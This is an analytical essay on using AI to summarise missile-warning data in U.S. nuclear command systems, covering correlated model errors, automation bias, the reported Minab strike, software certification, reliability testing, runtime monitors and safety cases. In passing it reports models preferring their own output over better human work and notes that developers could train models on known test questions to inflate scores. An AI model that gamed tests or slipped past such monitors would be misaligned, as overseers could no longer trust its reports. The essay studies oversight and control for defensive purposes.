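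According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4 per cent, but the vote provided no way to identify which model was right.

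In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* puts the correlation between two models' errors at 0.77. A standard formula gives the number of independent forecasters that n correlated ones are worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here r is the correlation. Three models with r = 0.77 are equivalent to 3 / 2.54, or about 1.2, independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* gives 1.3, which by this formula is the limit for any number of such models, so adding more would provide almost no benefit.

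Buying models from more companies may not help much. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) covers models from 20 providers and finds little diversity to exploit, probably because developers use similar training data and methods. Choosing dissimilar models did remove some of the errors. For missile warning, developers might have even less choice, because few organisations have the classified data and simulators.

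A model's evaluation of its own work is also questionable. Hong found that the models in Epoch's tests preferred their own output to better work by people.

Disagreement between models is still worth knowing about, because at least one of them must be wrong. Agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right. A better check would be one that fails in different ways from the AI, such as a fixed rule about how fast missiles can fly or a radar display that bypasses the model.

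### What AI could do better than people

The strongest argument for AI is that it can read everything, does not tire and can find contradictions that people miss. The evidence that it can read everything is good if the software works through the material piece by piece. Lin and colleagues used hospital stays with an average of 580 sentences each in the patients' notes. Their program scored every sentence and checked the most important ones against the summary in less than 20 seconds, for at most 13 cents. A warning crew has only minutes and could not read that much, but it could read a few sentences picked out by software. The evidence is weaker for putting everything into one request and asking for a single account, given the results on long inputs and many sources.

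Software does not tire, so it works equally well at any hour and checks the thousandth harmless report as thoroughly as the first. NORAD's officers might miss a small inconsistency in one of their many routine conferences. None of the studies here measured how often people in that position do so, so the size of software's advantage is uncertain.

Some direct evidence supports the third claim. Liu and colleagues examined 50 cases that their method had apparently got wrong, and attributed 28 of them to faults in the reference answers, including out-of-date answers and mistakes by the people who labelled the data. In those cases, the software's disagreement with the reference answer was useful information.

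This evidence favours an AI layer that makes many small checks over one that writes a single account. The first kind could alert an officer that a satellite reports four missiles and a radar reports none, and show both original reports. The officer could check the alert in seconds, so a false one would lose the crew only a little time, whereas a wrong summary could mislead them about the whole attack. The software would still miss some contradictions, about one in ten in Liu and colleagues' test, so the absence of an alert would not mean that the sources agreed.

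## What happens to human judgement when AI prepares the picture?

The United States has promised that people will stay in charge of its nuclear weapons, and none of the officers who want AI in NC3 proposes otherwise. The public promises mostly concern the decision itself, but an officer who judges an attack from an AI's summary depends on which information the software selected and how it worded it.

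### What governments have promised

The broadest commitment is in the Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. As the Congressional Research Service quotes it, the United States will keep a human "in the loop" for any action "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the commitment to warning and advice.

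The U.S. Congress took a narrower position in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the yearly defence act. It declared that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" and named three: the functioning of the weapons, the checking of messages from command authorities, and the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". None of these covers how the president learns of an attack. In the same section, Congress welcomed AI as an opportunity to strengthen the security of early-warning networks, provided that the military takes particular care.

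The promise with China is narrower still. When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the two countries had never said this before, as the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) records. The readout mentions no way to check that either side keeps the promise.

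In January 2026 the Congressional Research Service still described American policy using the 2022 wording and Section 1638. Both are statements of policy, so a later administration or Congress can replace them. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) calls the agreement with China a valuable first step that leaves much work to do.

### What a rule about the decision leaves open

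Suppose satellites report five launches, but the missiles have not yet risen high enough for radar to detect them. One summary might read "five missiles launched, radar confirmation pending". Another might read "unconfirmed satellite report, radars clear". Both are accurate, but the first implies that radar confirmation is merely delayed, while the second implies that the lack of radar detections is evidence against an attack. A president could reasonably react differently to each, so the wording could affect the decision even though a human makes it.

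The 2022 wording seems to cover this, since choosing those words is part of informing the president. But it is unclear what "in the loop" requires. If an officer approves the AI's summary without seeing the sensor reports, a human has taken part but has checked only whether the summary sounds plausible.

It is also unclear which actions are "critical". Software has filtered heat signals for decades, and no officer looks at every signal it discards. A strict reading of the promise would rule out this equipment, which already works well, while a loose reading would let an AI do nearly everything as long as a person signed the report. A more useful rule would list the facts a person must check against the original data, such as the number of missiles and which sensors have detected them.

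### Believing too much and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to act on a false alarm, or to overlook a problem because the machine has raised no alarm. The second error is harder to notice because nothing prompts a check.

People also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, in which they reject a machine's advice when they would do better to take it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites research in which people trusted a system less after it failed once, even if it was normally very reliable.

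Frequent false alarms give a crew good reason to doubt each alert. The anomaly detector in the earlier example produced 36 false alerts a day. If it also found one real fault a month, only about one alert in 1,080 would be real. A crew that dismissed them all would be right 99.9 per cent of the time but would miss every real fault.

The same crew could make both errors. It might ignore the AI's routine alerts, which are usually wrong, and then accept a confident report of an attack, a kind of report it has never seen before and has no record to judge by. Training that only raises or lowers the crew's trust in the system would make one of these errors worse.

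### An experiment in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn tested how readily people take advice from AI in a simple military task. They recruited 9,000 adults, about 1,000 each in Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each participant had to say whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's.

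Participants did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with partly or fully hidden aircraft and a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most of these ten rounds, after answering, they received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right. They also varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or as still in testing and training.

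Participants changed 23 per cent of their answers after receiving advice. This understates the advice's influence, because many of their initial answers will already have matched it. If half the advice was wrong, as the design suggests, it contradicted their initial answers about half the time. If participants also rarely abandoned an answer that the advice supported, they changed their answers to match the advice in nearly half of the disagreements.

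In an experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, people who knew a little about AI relied on it most. On an index combining knowledge, familiarity and experience, the estimated chance of changing an answer on an AI's advice was 20 per cent for people at the bottom, 25 per cent for those higher up, and 16 per cent for those at the top. For familiarity alone, the chance rose from 19 to 29 per cent, then fell to 22. A short introductory course on AI might therefore make officers more inclined to defer to it than no course would, though the experiment compared people with different levels of exposure to AI and did not train anyone.

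Participants were only 1.7 percentage points more likely to change their answer when told the AI was extensively tested than when told it was unfinished. Harder pictures and less time made them 3.5 points more likely to change it. Labelling an AI's summary "experimental" would probably offer little protection.

The reported rates of reliance combine good and bad advice, and changing an answer on good advice is sensible. The participants also had good reason to want help, since in practice they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five and guessing would give 2.5. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair stand-in for the junior personnel who identify aircraft. The argument is less convincing for NORAD's officers, who train for years, know the sensors and can telephone the sites. Officers might defer less, but they would also face far more pressure than someone answering a survey.

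### Petrov's reasons for doubt

On 26 September 1983, Soviet infrared satellites registered sunlight on clouds as five American missiles. The system assigned the warning a high confidence level, but the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm.

Petrov explained his reasoning in interviews years later. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new, and the ground radars had detected nothing. He also said he had never been certain.

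Each of these reasons came from outside the satellite system. If an AI had given him only a high-confidence warning of an attack, he would not have known that the warning came from satellites alone or how few missiles they had reported. He knew about the system's faults from working with it. Officers who spent years reading finished summaries might never learn which sensors to doubt.

His reasoning could have led him to dismiss a real attack. An enemy might launch only five missiles to destroy a few command posts, and the radars could not yet have seen missiles that had just left the United States. Even so, he could weigh the warning against something other than the computer's confidence in it.

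### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an American air-defence system whose computer tracks flying objects and classifies them for its crew. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both airmen. The computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

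Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents to human and machine failures that happened together. The automated tracking and the equipment for telling friend from enemy were both wrong. The units' practice was to default to the automated settings, so a crew member who doubted a classification had to depart from routine to act on the doubt.

British investigators found that the crew that fired on the Tornado also had only about a minute to decide. If the classification had been right, the missile would have been heading for their radar, and waiting could have killed them. They had the authority to hold fire, but little chance to find evidence that would justify doing so.

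Warning officers have longer than a minute and do not fire anything themselves. But they too would have to overrule a computer, and any delay would leave the president less time to decide. Their authority to disagree would be of little use unless they could find reasons to disagree within a minute or two.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles struck an elementary school in the town of Minab. More than 150 people died, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths.

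The deaths are established, but the Pentagon has published no findings on the cause. It opened a formal investigation in March after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault, according to an unnamed official in OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). Lawmakers demanded the results in July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. The United States had not officially accepted responsibility by September. The findings were still unpublished in late October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Nearly everything known about the cause therefore comes from officials speaking to journalists.

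Old data is the best-supported of the reported causes. American records listed the site as military, and Ynet's *Outdated intel likely led US to carry out deadly strike* cites a person familiar with the preliminary findings as saying that US Central Command used coordinates based on outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information. Some of this can be checked without the Pentagon, since commercial satellite images from 2018 reportedly show brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

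An analyst had reportedly noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a tool that had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late. Officers reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the record. An AI that read only the official database would also have missed the analyst's note, because nobody had built an interface between the two systems.

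AI's role in the strike is disputed. In March, officials told the New York Times that AI was an "unlikely" cause, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites mostly unnamed sources, who blamed the analysts who had compiled the target list before the war. But in September, officials involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI was among the failures. Bloomberg also reported that the Maven platform had recommended the site as a target.

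The accounts from March and September may both be right. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of the American reports, adds that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Maven's maker, Palantir, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence. On this account, the AI did not create the error, but people relied on it to catch one it was not checking for, and took the lack of an alert as a sign that the data were current.

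If this is what happened, the first step in fixing the problem is to tell users exactly what the software checks. A person may well have approved the strike, as the retired general David Petraeus believes. But a reviewer who sees the same outdated record the software used has little reason to object. There was also a lot to review, with about 1,000 targets suggested on the first day, or one every 86 seconds, according to earlier reports.

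Albergotti argues that AI could have prevented the strike, because it can compare old and new images and search public sources faster than analysts can. Central Command seems to agree. *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (The Yeshiva World, 2026) reports that the command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. An article in Lawfare blames the military's process for choosing targets, whether or not it uses AI, and this seems closest to the evidence. Searching public maps would be an easy and useful check, but staff could come to rely on it to catch errors that it cannot find, as they reportedly did with Maven.

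### What a display could show

The design of the screen affects whether officers can notice an error at all. The table compares five ways to present an AI's conclusions.

| Design | Error it could expose | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show each source and the age of its data | Old data that look current | More to read, and more data on slow links | Reported causes of the Minab strike |
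| Keep disagreements visible | A summary that hides a conflict | Harmless conflicts may distract the crew | The false alarm of June 1980 |
| Give access to sensor data | A fault in the shared software | Trained staff and separate links | The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 |
| Have people judge before they see the AI's view | Agreement that is only deference | Time and staff | Part of Horowitz and Kahn's method, without a comparison group |
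| Label the AI as tested or untested | Too much trust in an unfinished system | Almost none | Tested by Horowitz and Kahn, with a small effect |

Horowitz and Kahn compared only the label with an alternative. Real incidents support the first three designs. They show that the information was or would have been useful, but not how often a tired crew would look at it.

Data goes out of date much faster in missile warning than it did at Minab. A radar that detects no missiles and a radar that stopped reporting four minutes ago can both appear as a zero. An officer could tell them apart if the display showed the time of each radar's last report, which ordinary software could do without AI.

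A display should show only some of the disagreements between sensors. If it marked every difference between a satellite's count and a later radar count, the crew would learn to ignore the marks. It could instead mark a difference only when the time between the two counts cannot explain it.

Having an officer judge the evidence before seeing the AI's report is useful only if that first judgement is kept. Horowitz and Kahn's participants all answered before they saw any advice, and many still changed their answers to follow it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officers confirm 95 per cent of real attacks whether or not they have read the AI's report. When the AI raises a false alarm, an officer who has not read the report wrongly agrees 5 per cent of the time, and one who has read it 50 per cent. The first officer's agreement multiplies the odds of an attack by 19 (0.95 / 0.05), and the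 second officer's by only 1.9 (0.95 / 0.50). If the command post passes on only the officer's final view, most of the benefit of the independent check is lost.

One officer could therefore work from the sensor displays alone while another used the AI, and both judgements could go to the commander. This could work for a few essential facts, but not for the output of all 250 systems, because nobody can read that much unaided, which is why officers want AI. It would also keep some officers in practice at reading the sensors.

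### Whether crews need the help

The case for AI is that people may already be failing without it. Agahi argues that satellites, radars and intelligence sources produce more and more data, and analysts may struggle to process it quickly enough in a crisis. An overloaded officer also reads only some reports and leaves no record of the ones he skipped. Horowitz and colleagues add that good automation could give leaders more time to decide, but warn that users might surrender their judgement to it in a crisis.

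Agahi gives no figures for how often warning crews fall behind. The argument is stronger for intelligence analysts, who have thousands of documents and images to read, than for the officers on a warning conference, who receive a few processed reports. Using AI to help the analysts could reduce the load without putting AI between the sensors and the commander.

Critics think the debate about launch decisions misses the main danger. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* concerns "left of launch" operations, which use sabotage, cyberattacks or air strikes to stop an enemy's missiles before they take off. If AI wrongly predicted that an enemy was about to launch, leaders might order such an attack. A human would approve it, and it could be carried out without an American nuclear weapon, so it could fall outside all the promises about human control. The enemy might still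 see it as the start of a nuclear war.

The article draws on public documents, contracts and commanders' statements, so it is better evidence of what the military wants than of what its systems can do. The concern is still serious. A prediction that an enemy will launch is much harder to check than a report that it has launched, because no second sensor can confirm an intention.

Scharre and Depp's account makes all this look less urgent. In June 2026 they wrote that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating its AI efforts on planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work. Nuclear work continued, for example on the cybersecurity of NC3. The delay gives the military time to learn from mistakes in conventional war, if it publishes or at least shares what it finds. But AI in conventional systems such as Maven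 could still influence a nuclear decision indirectly.

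## How could such a system be tested and approved?

The United States has a strict process for approving software that could help to arm or launch a nuclear weapon. A learned model would break several of its rules, but most of the published rules would not apply to an AI layer that only summarises warnings. Officials would have to decide what evidence to require for such a layer. Testing can provide only part of that evidence, because the worst errors should be very rare and the systems that feed the AI keep changing.

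### How nuclear software gets approved

The Department of Defense's general policy, *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), commits the armed services to preventing a nuclear explosion in an accident, deliberate arming or launch without authority, inadvertent arming or launch, and unauthorised access "by physical or digital means". The reference to digital means is recent. The standards had not changed in substance since 1960, according to the department's press release *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*.

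The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Certification Program* (2020, last amended in March 2026) sets out the Air Force's procedure. When engineers want to change the software of a bomber that carries nuclear weapons, for example, the programme manager files an impact statement that describes the change and its likely effects. Specialists in safety, compatibility and operations review the statement. If they see no effect on certification, the process ends with a letter. Otherwise they list the tests and documents they need, and the manager turns the list into a plan. After the design passes, the command that will fly the bomber trains and inspects the first unit. The Air Force keeps a master list of certified items, and units may use only these in nuclear operations.

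The software must also meet the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020). This manual is mainly about "critical signals", the actions and messages that ready, launch or release a weapon, or make it safe again. Developers must trace each safety requirement down to the smallest unit of code, typically a single function. If the software can start or alter a critical signal, a separate organisation writes its own tests and examines the source code for both mistakes and sabotage. Finally, it compiles the code it examined and compares the result, bit for bit, with the version the developer delivered, to confirm that the same software is going into service.

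### Rules that do not suit a learned model

The Department of the Air Force counts data files and external parameters as software if they affect how a weapon system operates, so the numbers that make up most of a trained model would probably count too. The table shows how such a model would fare under some of the manual's rules.

| Rule | Could a learned model comply? |
|---|---|
| Trace each requirement to a unit of code | No, because no single part of the model holds the rule for, say, counting missiles |
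| Keep all source code readable, even if a program generated it | Only the code that runs the model, not the numbers |
| Use off-the-shelf software only after a full review of its source code | Not if the maker keeps the model secret; if the maker publishes it, reviewers can obtain the numbers but not read them |
| Include no unused code | Yes, but this would show very little |
| Never let software change its own instructions | Yes, if developers freeze the model after training |
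| Make the software run the same way every time | Yes, with fixed settings and fixed hardware |
| Test with data that represent real use | Only for peacetime, since nobody has recorded a nuclear attack |

A model can satisfy the rule on unused code without becoming any safer. Testers look for unused code by checking whether their tests run every statement in the program. In an ordinary warning program, the statements that handle a raid of 1,000 missiles run only if a test includes such a raid, so the check shows testers when they have forgotten to include one. A neural network can do the same arithmetic for one missile as for a thousand, so a single test may run every statement without showing how the network handles large raids.

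A model can be made to run the same way every time, but this takes care. Computers round as they add long sums, and different chips may add the numbers in a different order, so the same model can give slightly different answers on new hardware. The manual already requires the independent testers to examine the effects when engineers move certified software to another processor or rebuild it with changed tools.

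A programme office can request a deviation from any rule it cannot meet. For a learned model, it would need deviations from the tracing and readability rules, the ones that make an independent examination possible.

The Air Force has been revising the manual. Segura reports in *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria* that more than 80 specialists met for three days in 2025 to rewrite it, with publication expected later that year. The article mentions emerging technology and cybersecurity as reasons for the revision, but not AI.

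### Software that the rules do not reach

The manual covers software that handles data to target, arm, launch, release, authorise or monitor the use of a nuclear weapon, or to make it safe. It also covers software connected to these functions. An AI tool that summarised warning data would fall outside this definition unless its output went straight into a covered system. A tool that summarised missile status might be covered more readily, because it would connect to software that monitors weapons, although a mistake in the warning summary could do far more harm.

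The manual exempts the software used to plan aircraft missions from nuclear safety certification, because the operator establishes "human intent" by entering the target data into the weapon system. Officials might use the same reasoning to exempt an AI layer that summarizes warning data, since a president would read the summary and then decide. The exemption makes sense if the human checks what the software produced, but much less sense if the president has no time to check the summary.

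The rules on navigation support the opposite conclusion. Some weapon systems combine two independent navigation sources that work on different principles, such as inertial sensors and radar. Those sources may then need less examination, but the software that combines them would "most likely" need the strictest analysis, because it affects whether the weapon accepts the location of its target. An AI layer that combined infrared and radar warnings would be in the same position, and the Air Force could apply this existing principle to warning software.

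These rules also focus on the "never" half of always/never. If software fails to pass on a launch command, the manual treats the failure as a reliability problem and generally not a safety problem. By that logic, an AI layer that missed a real attack would still count as safe.

STRATCOM's testing instruction covers the "always" half, but only from the order onwards. Where feasible, flight tests begin with an exercise version of the emergency action message, by which point a real president would already have received the warning and decided. Hayes concludes that the move towards AI requires measures the instruction lacks, such as algorithm reliability and performance under cyberattack.

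There may be stricter, classified rules for warning software. The 2024 policy refers to a separate classified directive on the safety, security and control of nuclear command and control.

### How long a test would take

Suppose officials required an AI layer to make fewer than one false attack report a century. The number is only an example, and officers might still catch a false report before it reached the president. If false reports occur at a constant average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is:

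e^(−λT)

This chance falls to 5 per cent when λT is about 3. After T years without a false report, testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 3/T a year. To show that the rate is below one a century (0.01 a year), they need 3/0.01 = 300 years without a false report.

| Claim, with 95 per cent confidence | Failure-free time needed |
|---|---|
| Fewer than one failure a year | 3 years |
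| Fewer than one failure a decade | 30 years |
| Fewer than one failure a century | 300 years |
| Fewer than one failure in a billion hours, a common target for critical aircraft systems | About 342,000 years |

A single false report during the test would raise 300 years to about 474.

Testers could run 100 simulations in parallel for three years to collect 300 simulated years of data. This works only if the simulations are realistic and differ from one another. If all 100 leave out the same kind of sensor fault, the data won't show how the system handles that fault.

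Missed attacks need a separate test that uses simulations, because testers cannot wait for a real attack. If an AI layer recognises all n simulated attacks, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its miss rate is about 3/n. Showing that it misses fewer than one attack in a thousand would take about 3,000 simulated attacks without a miss. A computer could run these quickly, but the result would apply only to attacks like the simulated ones.

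Another calculation predicts how long a clean record will last. If testers begin by treating every failure rate as equally likely, the chance that a system with T clean years behind it will go another t years without failing is:

T / (T + t)

Judged only by its running time, a system that has run for three years without failure has a 50 per cent chance of three more failure-free years and about a 3 per cent chance of a failure-free century. These estimates are probably too pessimistic, because engineers also know other things about the system. The value of that other knowledge has been disputed for more than thirty years.

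### The 1993 papers and the replies to them

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical methods cannot show that software is reliable enough for life-critical use, because the tests would take far too long. They also rejected two alternatives. One is to measure how failures become rarer as programmers fix faults and extrapolate, but this still requires too much testing. The other is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and assume that the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli doubted this assumption and thought that no experiment could justify it at the very low failure rates required.

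In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered a wider range of evidence, including models that calculate a system's reliability from that of its parts, and arguments from good engineering practice. They found that combining several kinds of evidence would support stronger claims, but not claims of extremely high reliability.

A target of fewer than one false report a century, or one in about 877,000 hours, is more than a thousand times less demanding than the one in a billion hours that worried these researchers. The 1993 papers therefore do not show that the target is out of reach. However, the United States has only one national warning system, so it cannot add up operating hours the way an aircraft maker can from thousands of aircraft running the same software.

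Some engineers object that software has no failure rate, because it does not wear out and ordinary programs always give the same answer to the same input. The usual reply, which is sound, is that the inputs vary, so failures still come at unpredictable times. But this means that a failure rate depends on both the software and its surroundings, so a rate measured on peacetime data could be quite wrong in a war.

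Schneidewind (1997) was more hopeful in *Reliability Modeling for Safety-Critical Software*. He combined reliability predictions with risk analysis and rules for when to stop testing, and concluded that such predictions could increase trust in the Space Shuttle's flight software. That is a much weaker claim than a claim of one failure in a billion hours, so it does not contradict the 1993 papers. Such predictions also depend on a history of failures in the same software, which a new AI layer would not have.

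*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding class of software, while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, also concluded that engineers can scientifically justify only "relatively modest" levels of reliability.

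Testing has limits, so regulators also examine how engineers designed and wrote the software. The Air Force's manual relies heavily on this kind of evidence, including traced requirements and readable code. Most of it is unavailable for a learned model, so officials would have to depend more on testing than they do for ordinary software. I think this is the main obstacle to approving an AI layer the way the Air Force approves other nuclear software.

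### Retesting after every change

The 3/T formula assumes that the system stays the same during the test. If each of 250 systems changes once in two years, the AI layer's inputs change 125 times a year, or about every three days. To simulate 300 years of operation between changes, testers would need about 37,500 simulations running in parallel, or fewer if each ran faster than real time. That might be practical for a small classifier, but probably not for a large language model that processes all the inputs. Someone would also have to update the simulator after each change.

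Most changes should not require a full test. A sensible minimum depends on what changed:

| Change | Example | Minimum retest |
|---|---|---|
| A system's output stays identical | A programmer tidies up a radar's software | Replay recorded inputs and compare the outputs bit for bit |
| The format, units or timing change | A radar begins to report in kilometres | The converter, and every function that uses the field |
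| The data change in character | A new satellite detects fainter heat signals | The AI's handling of that source, alone and combined with others |
| The AI model changes | The developer supplies a new version | Everything |

Some harmful changes would not show up in the data. If engineers connected two radars to the same power supply, both would send the same reports as before, but a single fault could now disable both. The AI layer's owner would learn of the change only if the radars' owners reported it.

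Repairs can also introduce errors. Suppose a radar's clock has always been four seconds slow and the model has learned to correct for it. When a technician fixes the clock, the model's estimate of a missile's position becomes wrong by the distance the missile travels in four seconds. The technician would have no reason to suspect that fixing the radar had caused a problem elsewhere.

The Department of the Air Force has rules for such side effects in weapon software. If certified software changes and needs the strictest analysis again, the testers must examine every component that connects to it. If only a neighbouring program changes, the developer reruns the tests of critical signals and of the program's connections to the certified software. The Air Force may also order a new examination after many small changes, even if the critical software itself has not changed.

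The owners could reduce the work by releasing changes together, for example every three months. Each release would contain about 31 changes, and if a test failed, engineers would have to find which change or combination of changes caused the failure. Urgent security repairs could not wait for the next release, so the crew should be able to disconnect the AI layer from the changed source, or switch the layer off, until someone has retested it.

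The Air Force prohibits continuous delivery for critical software. In continuous delivery, developers put small updates into service as soon as they pass automatic tests. The Air Force allows this for other software if that software can receive data from the critical software but cannot send data back. Under this rule, developers could update an AI layer often, but its output could never feed automatically into software that affects a weapon. A person could still read the output and act on it.

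### Running in shadow

In a shadow test, the AI layer receives the same live data as the warning officers, but nobody acts on its output. Testers later compare its conclusions with the officers' conclusions. This is the best way to learn how the software handles real noise, missing messages and ordinary changes. If officers still held display conferences as often as in 1979 and 1980, a three-year test would provide about 7,400 comparisons.

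Three years without a false attack report would support a claim of fewer than one a year, which is useful for an advisory tool but far from establishing a rate of one a century. When the AI and the officers disagreed, someone would have to find out which was right, because treating the officers' answers as correct would hide cases where the software did better.

A shadow test cannot show whether the AI would recognise a real attack. It also cannot show how officers would behave once they relied on the AI, since they work without it during the test. Testers would have to study both in exercises, on computers with no connection to the live system, to avoid a repeat of November 1979, when test data entered NORAD's live warning system and falsely indicated a Soviet attack. Running two systems side by side also costs money, as the Air Force found at Cheyenne Mountain.

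### Read-only connections and independent paths

A read-only connection lets the AI layer receive data but send nothing back. Engineers can verify this by inspecting the hardware, which makes it one of the few properties of an AI system that they can establish with near certainty. The Air Force's rules for one-way links require the critical software to send its status without waiting for the other program to ask, because even a request is a message that could cause trouble.

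The connection protects the sensors and the weapons from the AI, but officers can still read a wrong summary and believe it.

Testers could measure how well an independent path, such as direct sensor displays and voice lines, helps officers notice when the AI's summary is wrong. In an exercise, they could give the AI false data, leave the sensor displays correct and see whether the crew notices. If crews noticed in all 60 exercises, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the share they miss would be about 5 per cent. Crews on real duty at three in the morning might miss more errors than crews in an exercise, who expect to be tested.

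The path has to be independent in its software as well as its wiring. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) explains why software is particularly prone to failures that affect several components at once. A second AI model would therefore be a poor backup. A plain display of each sensor's output is safer because it contains much less software that could fail.

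### Proofs and monitors

A formal proof shows mathematically that a program has a certain property for every possible input, including inputs no tester would think of. Engineers could probably prove that a converter never drops a message, or that the screen never shows "confirmed by radar" without a valid radar report. But they could not prove that the AI correctly recognises an attack, because nobody can define exactly what an attack looks like in the data.

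Johnson and Butler add in *Design for Validation* that proof is practical only if engineers design the system for it, with few interacting parts. The simple parts of an AI layer should therefore be separate programs, so that engineers can prove them correct without analysing the model. Even then, a proof can miss behaviour that the mathematical description of a program leaves out, as happened with the translated COBOL programs.

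A runtime monitor is a small program or device that checks the system while it operates. It could compare the number of missiles in the AI's summary with the number in the correlated reports, and block the summary if they differ. The Air Force's manual describes a simpler device for weapons, which deactivates all critical functions if a regular "keep alive" message from the main processor stops. Because the device does only one thing, engineers can examine it thoroughly and need less proof that the complicated software it monitors is reliable.

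The idea does not transfer directly to warning systems, because a warning screen has no obvious safe state comparable to a weapon being unable to detonate. If the monitor blanks the screen, it may hide an attack, and if it leaves the last picture up, officers may mistake old data for new. The monitor's best response would be to announce that the AI has failed and switch the crew to the direct displays. A monitor also catches only the errors its designers thought of. It could detect a wrong count, but not a summary that gives the right count while making weak evidence sound strong.

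### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts from a claim, such as "fewer than one false attack report a century", and sets out the evidence and assumptions behind it. For an AI layer, the evidence might be 300 years of simulated operation, three years of shadow operation and a record of crews noticing errors in exercises. One assumption would be that the simulated sensor faults resemble real ones.

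Writing the argument down lets reviewers challenge each assumption separately and lets engineers see which parts a later change undermines. For example, if a new satellite replaces an old one, any evidence that depends on the old satellite's data needs to be re-examined.

However, a safety case creates no new evidence, and a well-written one can make weak evidence look stronger than it is, especially if its authors work for the organisation seeking approval. Combining several kinds of evidence also helps less than it appears to if they share a weakness. For example, the simulations and exercises may both rest on the same guess about how an enemy would attack.

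### Outside review

The Air Force's strict rules for independent testers would suit AI well. For closer examinations, the testers cannot belong to the same company as the developers, and they may not tell the developers how they test. The development team may not hire a former tester for at least three years. Fault reports must not reveal which test found the fault. This secrecy also helps with a learned model, because developers who knew the test questions could train the model on them and raise its score without otherwise improving it.

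Reviewers can find errors and bad assumptions that the developers have stopped noticing. But they cannot find sabotage by reading a model's weights, as they might by reading source code, so they would also have to investigate where the model and its training data came from. Few people may be able to do this work. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* points out that the builders of advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. Reviewers would also need security clearances, which reduces the number further.

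### Fail-safe reviews and cyber assessments

A fail-safe review is a broad, independent examination of how nuclear weapons and related systems might lead to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Certification usually covers one item at a time, so a fail-safe review can find dangers that arise from how items interact. In the defence act for fiscal 2022, Congress ordered such a review of American nuclear weapons, their command systems and ITW/AA, according to the Congressional Research Service. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review endorsed it. Including ITW/AA matters because the published software rules largely leave out warning systems.

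A separate law requires the Pentagon to assess every year how well NC3 could withstand cyberattacks. Such an assessment could reveal whether an intruder can alter the data that an AI layer reads, but not whether the AI draws the right conclusion from unaltered data.

In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, called for new fail-safe reviews that cover AI in every country with nuclear weapons. Isabelle Williams, who wrote the appeal, argues that AI may invalidate three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that governments can adequately test the technology.

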